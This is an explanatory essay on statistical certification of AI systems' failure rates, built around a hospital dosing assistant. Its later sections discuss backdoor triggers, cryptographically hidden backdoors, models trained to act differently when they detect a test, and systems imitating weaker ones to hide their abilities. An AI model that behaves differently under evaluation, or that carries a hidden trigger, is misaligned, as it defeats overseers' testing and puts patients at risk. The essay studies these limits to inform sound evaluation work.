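If a system passes 2,995 tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The number of clean tests needed to establish a limit *p* at this confidence is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small. A limit of 1 in a million therefore takes about 3 million clean tests. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the limit. At the 0.1% limit, 99% confidence takes only 4,603 clean tests.

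The rule can reject assistants whose failure rate is well within the limit. An assistant that fails on 1 question in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure.

### When some tests fail

For tests with failures, the usual method is the interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If *k* of *n* tests fail, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly α:

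Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* tests fail. With *k* = 0, this becomes the zero-failure rule.

Suppose the hospital planned 5,000 tests and found 2 unsafe answers. The observed rate is 0.04%, well under the 0.1% limit. But an assistant with a true rate of 0.1% would produce 2 or fewer failures about 12% of the time, so the hospital can't reject that rate at 95% confidence. At *p* = 0.126%, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 failures are about 0.2%, 1.2% and 3.6%, which add up to 5%. The upper confidence limit is therefore 0.126%, so the assistant doesn't pass. A two-sided interval splits the 5% risk between an upper and a lower limit, and here it runs from about 0.005% to 0.144%.

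A hospital that expects an occasional failure during testing can allow for it by running more tests. Each plan below gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |

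### Stopping when the results look good

The hospital has to choose one row of the table in advance. Suppose it instead certifies the assistant if there are no failures in the first 2,995 tests, at most 1 in the first 4,742, or at most 2 in the first 6,294. An assistant exactly at the limit then has three chances to pass, and it passes about 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. Repeating the 2,995 tests until one run is clean is worse, because that assistant is more likely than not to pass within 14 runs. The same happens if the developer changes the assistant after each failed run without improving it.

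Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let the hospital look at the results after every question. One version keeps a score that starts at 1. Each safe answer multiplies the score by 0.9998/0.999, and each unsafe answer multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, or one fifth. The hospital certifies the assistant if the score ever reaches 20. Here 0.0002 is the hospital's guess at a good assistant's failure rate. A poor guess increases the number of tests needed but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

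If the true failure rate is 0.1% or higher, no test raises the expected score. By Ville's inequality, the score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Being able to stop at any time requires about 750 more tests, so a run with no unsafe answers now has to last 3,743 tests. Each unsafe answer adds about 2,011 more.

### Related questions and repeated tries

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes independent tests. Suppose the hospital collects 300 questions and writes ten versions of each. If the assistant always passes or fails all ten versions together, 3,000 answers without a failure give no more information than 300, and the 95% bound is about 1%, ten times the limit. To be safe, the hospital can draw each question independently from the log or count each group of ten as one test.

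Weaker dependence between tests can also significantly affect the reliability that an assessor can claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier calculations in which small departures from independence had this effect.

Testing a model once on each prompt doesn't show how consistently it answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

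A model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent tries in a row right only 88.5% of the time, so some drop is unavoidable. The figures also don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

For rare failures the difference can be far larger. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely token. When it sampled tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

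The hospital's requirement is about how many answers are unsafe, so it makes sense to test each question with one random try. But this test can't distinguish an assistant that always fails on 1 question in 1,000 from one that fails once in 1,000 tries on every question, because both have a failure rate of 0.1%. In the first case, the hospital might find those questions and block them. In the second, any nurse who asks the same question often enough will get an unsafe answer.

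### Mistakes by the judge

At two minutes each, judging 2,995 answers takes a pharmacist about 100 hours, so the hospital may prefer to use a language model as the judge. Published agreement rates suggest that such judges are far too inaccurate to support a 0.1% claim on their own. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for robots' social behaviour, a language-model judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the items they scored, which is about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

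A judge can also give the same answer different scores when it is run again. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark for factual questions with lists as answers, had one judge score 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Only 86–90% of answers got the same score every time, yet each model's average moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. The errors largely cancel in an average, which makes the judge useful for ranking models, but they do not cancel when 999 answers in 1,000 are safe, because almost all the mistakes are then safe answers marked unsafe.

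Let *c* be the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The hospital observes a rate of

*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.001, *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, the observed rate is about 10%, and fewer than 1 in 100 flagged answers is unsafe. A pharmacist can remove the false alarms by reviewing every flagged answer, but won't see the unsafe answers that the judge passed, so the observed rate becomes *cp*. If the judge catches only half of the unsafe answers, the hospital has to bound the observed rate at 0.05% to bound *p* at 0.1%, which takes 5,990 clean tests.

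To measure *c*, the hospital can mix known unsafe answers into the test. If the judge catches all 100 randomly chosen examples, *c* is at least 97% with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure rule. The examples have to resemble the assistant's own mistakes, because a judge that catches every tenfold overdose may still miss a dose that is 10% too high.

### Many claims at once

Suppose the hospital wants a separate certificate for each of ten wards and runs 2,995 tests on each. If the assistant's rate is at the limit in all ten, the chance that at least one ward wrongly gets a certificate is about 40%. The union bound controls this risk. For any events *A*₁, …, *A*ₖ,

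Pr(*A*₁ or … or *A*ₖ) ≤ Pr(*A*₁) + … + Pr(*A*ₖ).

The hospital can therefore allow each ward a 0.5% risk of a false certificate, so that the ten risks add up to at most 5%. Each ward then needs 5,296 tests without a failure. Choosing the best of ten assistants by their test results requires the same correction, because the best result may be due to luck. By the union bound, a 95% bound on the judge's catch rate and a 95% bound on the observed failure rate hold simultaneously with at least 90% confidence.

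### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps. Suppose the hospital's agent reads a patient's record, looks up drugs, calculates doses and drafts an order in 50 steps, and each step fails at most 0.1% of the time. By the union bound, the chance that any step fails is at most

50 × 0.001 = 0.05, or 5%.

This does not require assuming that the steps fail independently. Assuming independence would lower the figure only slightly, to 4.9%. The step failure rates must still be the rates that occur in real tasks, because each step works on the results of earlier ones. It is enough to bound how often each step fails when all earlier steps have succeeded, because any task with a failure has a first failed step.

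To show this way that the whole task's failure rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would have to bound each step's failure rate at 0.002%, which takes about 150,000 tests without a failure. With 50 different kinds of step, that is about 7.5 million tests, before any correction for making 50 claims. Testing whole tasks instead takes 2,995 runs without a failure, or about 150,000 steps in total.

Whole-task tests also count task failures directly. A step-by-step count would treat an early mistake as a failure even if the agent corrected it before it did any harm. It can also miss failures that come from a combination of steps, such as two doses that are each within the limit but dangerous when given an hour apart. Step tests make more sense when whole tasks are slow or expensive to run, or when many different tasks share the same few steps.

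### Certifiers for language models

Several research tools apply this procedure to language models. The main work is defining a distribution of prompts from which a program can draw independent samples. Two early examples are QuaCer-B, which tests whether answers change with details such as a person's gender, and QuaCer-C, which tests reading comprehension with questions built from a graph of linked facts.

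*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for this approach. The user describes possible situations as a graph. The program draws random pieces of the graph and turns them into prompts. For the dose assistant, the graph could link each drug to the illnesses and body weights that nurses might mention with it. The program sends the prompts to the model, counts the acceptable answers and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval.

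Lumos can express a specification for whole conversations. The specification comes from earlier work that linked harmful questions with similar meanings. A random path through those links gives a conversation that moves naturally from one question to the next. Each test is one such conversation, and it fails if any answer is harmful, so the certificate bounds the share of conversations with at least one harmful answer.

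Some published certificates give lower bounds on a model's failure rate. Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave unsafe or incorrect driving advice at least 90% of the time when asked about right turns in the rain. Qwen-3 4B, a small text model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information on prompts designed to extract it. For the email result, Chaudhary and colleagues added a tool that uses the model's token probabilities to bound the chance of a leak for each prompt.

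A system that checks every answer can give certainty about each one it releases, so Lumos goes too far in calling black-box statistical certification the strongest attainable guarantee for real-world deployments. A Lumos certificate covers only the distribution of prompts that somebody programmed. The program generates these prompts independently, but nothing in the method makes them resemble what nurses ask.

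### A proposal for regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose statistical certificates for the assessments that the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of input variations that the system must handle, neither of which the Act specifies. The developer then tests the system against both. Separating the value judgement from the measurement is a good idea, and it would work with any of the tests above.

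The proposed tools, RoMA and gRoMA, add an assumption about the system's behaviour. RoMA starts from one correctly classified input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong class. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the normal curve to calculate how often the score would cross a danger threshold. It can therefore estimate the chance of a failure that never occurred in the sample. gRoMA averages the results over many randomly chosen inputs.

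This method needs the system's confidence scores as well as its final answers, and the result depends on the normal curve fitting the scores far from the middle. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on a 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance network. For language models with random typing errors in the input, however, the scores often failed the test for normality, so the formal guarantee did not apply. The estimates were still close, but in one case RoMA gave 94.44% robust against a true figure of 94.61%, and that error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than the hospital's allowance of 0.1.

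The last step of gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average without using the fact that failures are rare. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1% takes about 1.5 million samples, 500 times as many as the zero-failure rule. The paper's main example is an automatic braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Levy and Perl note that a developer could calculate the required sample size in advance, but they don't give the number. A margin of 10⁻⁹ at their 99% confidence level would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ images. They present the example as a proof of concept, and it includes no measurements from a real braking system.

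### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from civil aviation, where it has long been the maximum rate allowed for catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

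In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate rates like this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They treated the software as a black box that fails on each input with a fixed probability. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight means one failure every 10¹⁰ hours on average. One copy of the software would have to run for about 1.14 million years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would need 114 years.

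Engineers had hoped to shorten the tests by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

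Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose two assistants each fail on 1 question in 1,000, and the hospital releases an answer only when both agree. Multiplying the rates to claim a failure rate of 1 in a million requires the failures to be independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two language models with similar training data may well share mistakes too.

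*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). This figure follows from the zero-failure rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

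The dose assistant is an easier case, because its limit is higher and applies to each question instead of each hour. A computer can collect 2,995 answers in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can work for systems that receive few inputs in use and run quickly in tests. The hospital's difficulty would be judging the answers. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each answer would need more than 50 working years to judge the 3 million required for a limit of 1 in a million.

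### What a prior adds

An assessor who already has good reason to trust an assistant might need fewer tests. Bayesian inference combines the assessor's prior belief with the test results to give a probability that this particular assistant is acceptable, which a confidence level does not provide.

Littlewood and Strigini show how little a clean test contributes when the assessor has no prior knowledge. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is

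*t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀).

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. An assessor who wants an even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours must first observe that many, or start with a strong belief that the system is that reliable.

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs about the failure rate, and the method finds the worst result that any prior consistent with them could give. Salako and Muhammad solve a general version of this problem for the probability that the software will handle the next *m* requests without a failure.

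A simpler version shows what the hospital could gain. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before testing, that the assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and has no other beliefs about it. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% sits just above the limit of 1 in 1,000. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the rate is within the limit is at least

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

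This reaches 95% after 830 failure-free tests, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure rule. But if the evidence justified only 50% prior confidence, 830 tests would give a probability of 68%, and reaching 95% would take 3,270. The prior accounts for most of the reduction in tests, so the certificate should state that prior and the evidence for it.

A developer's track record is usually weak evidence. If its last ten assistants all met the limit, and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, of meeting it too. That assumes the new assistant is as similar to the old ones as they were to each other, which is doubtful if it uses a new model. The calculation also treats the tests as independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests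 that may be correlated.

### What a regular tail adds

Another way to reach lower rates is to assume that rare failures follow the same pattern as less rare ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). It uses each question's elicitation probability, the chance that one random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but nonzero even if the model has never failed on the question, so a test without failures can still reveal which questions are riskiest.

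The method works as follows.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test question, from token probabilities or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line means that the exponent of the highest *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has *p* = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has *p* = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast for 10,000 questions is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, and for 100,000 it is about 1.7%.

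Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

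For a certificate, underestimates are the dangerous errors. The new method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Its forecasts of the chance of at least one failure across all requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude when based on 1,000 test requests. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they aren't guarantees because the method has no stated confidence level.

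Estimating the elicitation probabilities takes many samples when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, which requires access to the model's internals. They altered the model to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift a question's risk by several orders of magnitude, so the estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

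Developers could also try to make the extrapolation more reliable during training. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) repeatedly splits the training tasks into a small set and a large set that stands in for deployment, and trains agents so that their results on the small set predict their worst case on the large one.

The extrapolation can still fail. It uses only ten scores, so a few unusual questions can change the slope of the line. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 questions to a billion would go well beyond their evidence. They also drew the test and deployment questions from the same distribution, whereas real attackers adapt to the model's answers. If the assistant has a trigger that no test question contains,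 the ten highest scores will not reveal it.

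## What output testing cannot show

A trigger is a set of inputs on which a system behaves differently than it does on others. Suppose pharmacists type the hospital's test questions by hand, but a tenth of the nurses' questions will come through a new app that adds the ward's name as a first line. If the assistant recommends an unsafe dose whenever that line appears, it fails on a tenth of the questions in use and can still pass every test. An attacker might plant such a fault, but training could also produce one by accident.

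*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the error in estimating a system's failure rate in use when the tester sees only outputs. The bound holds for every way of analysing the test results. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in its tests and then goes to a customer in a snowy region.

### Two assistants that look the same

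The argument compares a safe assistant with an unsafe one that gives the same answers except on the trigger. It uses four quantities, two of which are written with letters that had other meanings in the earlier formula for confidence.

- ε is the probability that a test question is in the trigger.
- δ is the probability that a question in use is in the trigger.
- *L*, the loss gap, is how much worse the unsafe assistant does on the trigger than elsewhere, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 1 if every answer on the trigger is unsafe and every other answer is safe.
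- *m* is the number of tests.

If the safe assistant never fails, its failure rate in use is 0 and the unsafe one's is δ*L*. A tester has to tell these apart from the test results, so the argument needs a measure of how different the two sets of results can look. The usual measure is the total variation distance. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q*, it is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event *A*:

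TV(*P*, *Q*) = max |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The distance between one flip of a fair coin and one flip of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1.

The bound then takes four steps.

1. Give both assistants the same random test question. Their answers can differ only if the question is in the trigger, which has probability ε. No event can therefore be more than ε likelier with one assistant than with the other, so the distance is at most ε.
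2. Give both assistants the same *m* random questions. Their results can differ only if at least one question is in the trigger, so the distance is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. Let a coin flip decide which assistant the tester gets. Even the best rule for guessing which one it is goes wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. By the second step, that is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2.
4. Treat the tester's estimate of the failure rate as a guess. An estimate below δ*L*/2 means "safe", and anything else means "unsafe". Whenever the guess is wrong, the estimate is off by at least δ*L*/2.

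Multiplying the size of the error by its probability gives an average error of at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is an average over the two assistants, so at least one of them has an expected error this large or larger. Statisticians call this technique Le Cam's two-point method.

### A true certificate and a bad assistant

Suppose the app's extra line appears in 1 test question in a million and 1 question in ten in use. With ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.1, *L* = 1 and *m* = 100,000, the factor (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, and the worst-case expected error is at least

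0.025 × 0.905 ≈ 0.023.

That is 23 times the hospital's limit of 0.001. Yet by the zero-failure rule, 100,000 clean tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on the test distribution is below about 0.003%. This certificate is true even for the unsafe assistant, which fails on 1 in a million test questions but gives an unsafe answer to 1 in 10 questions from nurses.

The worst-case error is about twice the bound, because the fourth step counts only half of the gap between the two failure rates. For these two assistants, the best estimate after a clean run is about 4.75%. If the assistant is safe, that estimate is always off by 4.75 percentage points. If it is unsafe, the estimate is off by 5.25 points in the 90.5% of runs that are clean, which also averages to about 4.75 points over all runs. A tester who reports 0% after every clean run is right about the safe assistant but usually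 off by ten points about the unsafe one.

The same reasoning applies to a pass-or-fail certificate for the failure rate in use. At 95% confidence, the procedure must pass the unsafe assistant at most 5% of the time. The probability of any event differs by at most 9.5 percentage points between the two assistants, so the procedure can pass the safe one at most 14.5% of the time.

Extra tests make little difference until *m* gets close to 1/ε. While *m*ε is at most 1/6, the bound stays above a fifth of δ*L*. In the example, it takes a million tests on average to find the first trigger question, and about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

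Srivastava's theorem on the number of tests contains a small error. It states that detection "requires" ln(1/η)/ε tests, rounded up, if the tester accepts a probability η of missing the trigger. The proof uses the inequality (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−*m*ε), which shows only that this many tests suffice. The zero-failure rule gives the exact number, which for ε = 0.001 and η = 0.05 is 2,995 rather than the theorem's 2,996.

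### Choosing each question in the light of earlier answers

A good tester would use earlier answers to choose some of the questions, rather than drawing them all at random. After an odd answer, a pharmacist testing the system would ask follow-up questions, change the wording or ask about another drug. This often finds faults that random sampling misses, because a system that fails on one question tends to fail on related ones.

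In the worst case, however, it doesn't help. Suppose every possible question gets its own random number between 0 and 1, and the trigger consists of all questions whose number is below ε. Srivastava generates the numbers with a formula that makes any *m* of them independent. Safe answers to earlier questions then give no clue about where the trigger is, so each new question hits it with probability ε, however the tester chose it. By the union bound, *m* questions hit it with probability at most *m*ε. The worst-case expected error is therefore at least

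(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

This bound contains ε where the earlier one had δ because a trigger scattered at random over all questions contains, on average, a share ε of the nurses' questions too. The two assistants' failure rates in use then differ by only ε*L on average, so a tester who mistakes one for the other makes a much smaller error.

With the numbers from the example, the bound is about 0.0000002. For any ε, the bound is at most 1/(16*m*), which is below the hospital's limit once the hospital has run 63 tests. A hospital that runs thousands of tests can mostly ignore the bound.

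The error is again the larger one if the questions in use depend on the trigger, as they would if someone who knew the trigger were sending them. Srivastava attributes the error in that case to the tester's limited computing power, but a limit on the number of tests is enough to produce it. If the tester knows neither the trigger nor the questions in use, then even with unlimited computing power the same steps give (δ*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), which is again about 0.023 in the example. A tester who knows what nurses will ask can address this by asking the same questions.

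### Triggers hidden by cryptography

Enough tests would eventually find the triggers described so far, but a dishonest trainer can use cryptography to hide a trigger in any model so well that no feasible number of output tests would find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. For some training methods, the trigger stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data.

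Srivastava proves a related result in which whoever supplies the inputs in use holds the secret. Every input in use is then in the trigger, so δ = 1, but an efficient tester who sees only outputs can barely do better than a coin flip at telling the safe system from the unsafe one. The proof assumes that the tester cannot separately run the calculation that recognises the trigger. It also relies on unproven cryptographic assumptions, though much of computer security relies on similar ones.

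These results mean that a hospital that buys its assistant from a supplier it doesn't trust cannot rely on output testing alone. The hospital could still check each answer against the dosing table before a nurse sees it.

### When the system can tell a test from real use

Several other papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions from different starting points. The main theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) is that if two systems behave identically in every situation a test covers and differently elsewhere, the test can't tell them apart. This is the two-model argument with ε = 0, and the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal one.

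A simulation in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. Two programs each have to cross a grid with patches of deadly lava. Blue guardrails always line the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in use. One program always avoids the lava, while the other takes the safe path when it detects many guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Santos-Grueiro ran each program 100,000 times in each setting.

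| Program | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Relies on the guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The second program did slightly better in the tests. Santos-Grueiro wrote it to behave this way, so the simulation illustrates the argument but gives no evidence about trained systems.

The paper also contains a positive result that the two-model argument lacks. Let *I* be the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is being tested or used, which measures how much the observations reveal about the setting. If tests and use are equally likely beforehand, the total variation distance between the system's behaviour in the two settings is at most

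√(2*I*).

If the observations give no clue about whether the system is being tested or used, *I* is zero and even a hostile system must behave the same way in use as in the tests.

Even small clues matter, though. Suppose the only clue is a yes-or-no feature of the question that identifies the setting correctly 60% of the time. Then *I* is about 0.02, and the failure rates in tests and in use can differ by up to 20 percentage points. If the hospital wanted to guarantee this way that the difference was at most 0.05 percentage points, half of its total allowance, it would have to ensure that nobody could tell test questions from real ones more than 50.025% of the time. That is very demanding, and some models do recognise tests.

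### What testing every input would show

If a tester could try every input, the two-model argument would no longer apply, because one of the inputs would be in the trigger. Testing every input would also settle whether the assistant meets the hospital's requirement, at least if it always gives the same answer to the same question. Mahran (2026) shows in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that even this would not establish what the system is unable to do.

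Mahran describes any agent, including the tester, by which inputs it can tell apart. The agent sorts all possible inputs into groups, and its reply depends only on the group. This assumes the agent has no memory from one input to the next. Any random seed counts as part of the input.

Suppose an assistant can't tell "mg" from "mcg" (micrograms). It has to give the same reply to two orders that differ only in the unit. If no reply is right for both, a tester who asks about both will catch the mistake. An assistant that can tell the units apart might answer correctly, but it could also ignore the difference and give exactly the same replies as the first assistant, in which case no test of outputs can distinguish the two.

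Passing a test can show that a system makes a distinction, but failing one doesn't show that it can't. Even exhaustive testing therefore certifies only a lower bound on what the system can tell apart, which Mahran calls a floor. Poor results are also unreliable evidence that a system is hiding its abilities. With exhaustive testing, treating them as evidence flags honest systems that are weaker than the tester and misses a system that perfectly imitates the tester's own level.

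The result adds to the two-model argument because it holds for any number of tests. It also affects how a hospital could use Santos-Grueiro's positive result, that an assistant's behaviour in tests carries over to real use if it can't recognise a test. Outputs alone can't establish that the assistant is unable to recognise a test, because that would set an upper limit on what it can tell apart. The hospital would have to make the tests and real use look alike, which it can check without knowing anything about the assistant.

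Mahran's theorem shows that a perfect imitation of a weaker system exists, but a real system would also have to work out how the weaker one behaves and reproduce that behavior without mistakes.

### Is every certificate impossible?

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable (fast enough to run in practice) if the property has to hold for every possible input. Two theorems support this claim on different grounds.

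The first theorem covers verifiers that have the weights. It relies on known results, including one that deciding simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in every case. For systems that can run any program, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. This obstacle is separate from the two-model argument, which does not involve weights.

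Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to deployed language models, because, as Agarwal notes, their input length and numerical precision are limited. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point about networks that run for a fixed number of steps. These networks always finish, so the question is decidable, even if answering it would take far too long.

The second theorem uses the two-model argument again. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, there are two systems that give the same outputs on all of them, only one of which is aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the same idea to arbitrary programs, where one violation outside the tested region breaks the property.

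The proof of the second theorem applies to verifiers that see only outputs. It doesn't show that a fast, sound verifier with access to the weights must be incomplete. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, but in the proof the two systems get the same verdict because they gave the same answers to the verifier's questions. A verifier with the weights can also inspect how the systems differ internally.

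In the paper's example, each system has a threshold between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 for any number above the threshold and 0 for the rest. A system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same output for all numbers except those between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries only 0.1, 0.2 and so on can't tell them apart, though only the first is aligned. A verifier who can read the threshold only needs to compare it with 0.05.

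Agarwal also proves that a sound tester with *n* fixed questions must wrongly reject aligned systems whose thresholds fill an interval of length at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)). With nine evenly spaced questions, this interval contains every threshold from 0 to 0.05, so the tester can't certify any system. The result assumes that the limit is in the worst possible place between the questions. A tester who knows that the limit is 0.05 can ask about 0.05. An output of 1 proves that the threshold is lower, and an output of 0 proves that it is 0.05 or higher. This one question is enough to classify every system correctly except one whose threshold is exactly 0.05.

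The paper usefully describes what remains possible when a verifier gives up one of the three properties. A slow verifier can be sound and complete for a small network. A fast one can be sound if it covers only a limited set of inputs. Statistical testing carries a small risk of certifying a bad system. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which property it gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out.

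### How much the worst case matters

All these theorems concern the worst system that fits their assumptions. They don't show that trained models contain triggers, and Srivastava lists this among the paper's limitations. A hospital could reasonably answer that the assistant it is buying isn't the worst case.

Evidence about deliberately trained triggers is mixed. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its instructions indicated a test and another when they indicated real use. On new questions with the original instructions, the model always chose the intended label. With reworded instructions, it chose the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and gave neither label in two thirds of them. When the reworded instructions indicated real use, it gave the label for real use once in 1,440 cases. The trigger was therefore tied to exact wording,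 which makes it far cruder than the ones in the theorems. Such a trigger is easy to disrupt but also hard to find by chance, so the result is only partly reassuring.

One way to avoid the theorems' limits is to restrict the class of systems. In the threshold example, knowing that a system has a single threshold replaces an endless series of tests with one question. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* proposes building systems only from parts and operations that preserve the required property. Nobody then has to test for the property afterwards, but someone has to design the parts and prove that they preserve it.

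Restrictions on how a trigger got into the model can also help. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on some of the training examples. Such an attacker can't install a cryptographically hidden trigger, because the model learns the trigger from labelled examples during training. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the trigger. This is compatible with the results of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, whose triggers get into the model by other routes.

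Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn. The result helps most after an incident, when the defender has examples of the triggered behavior. A hospital that has only clean test results has no such examples, so it can't use this method to find out whether a trigger exists.

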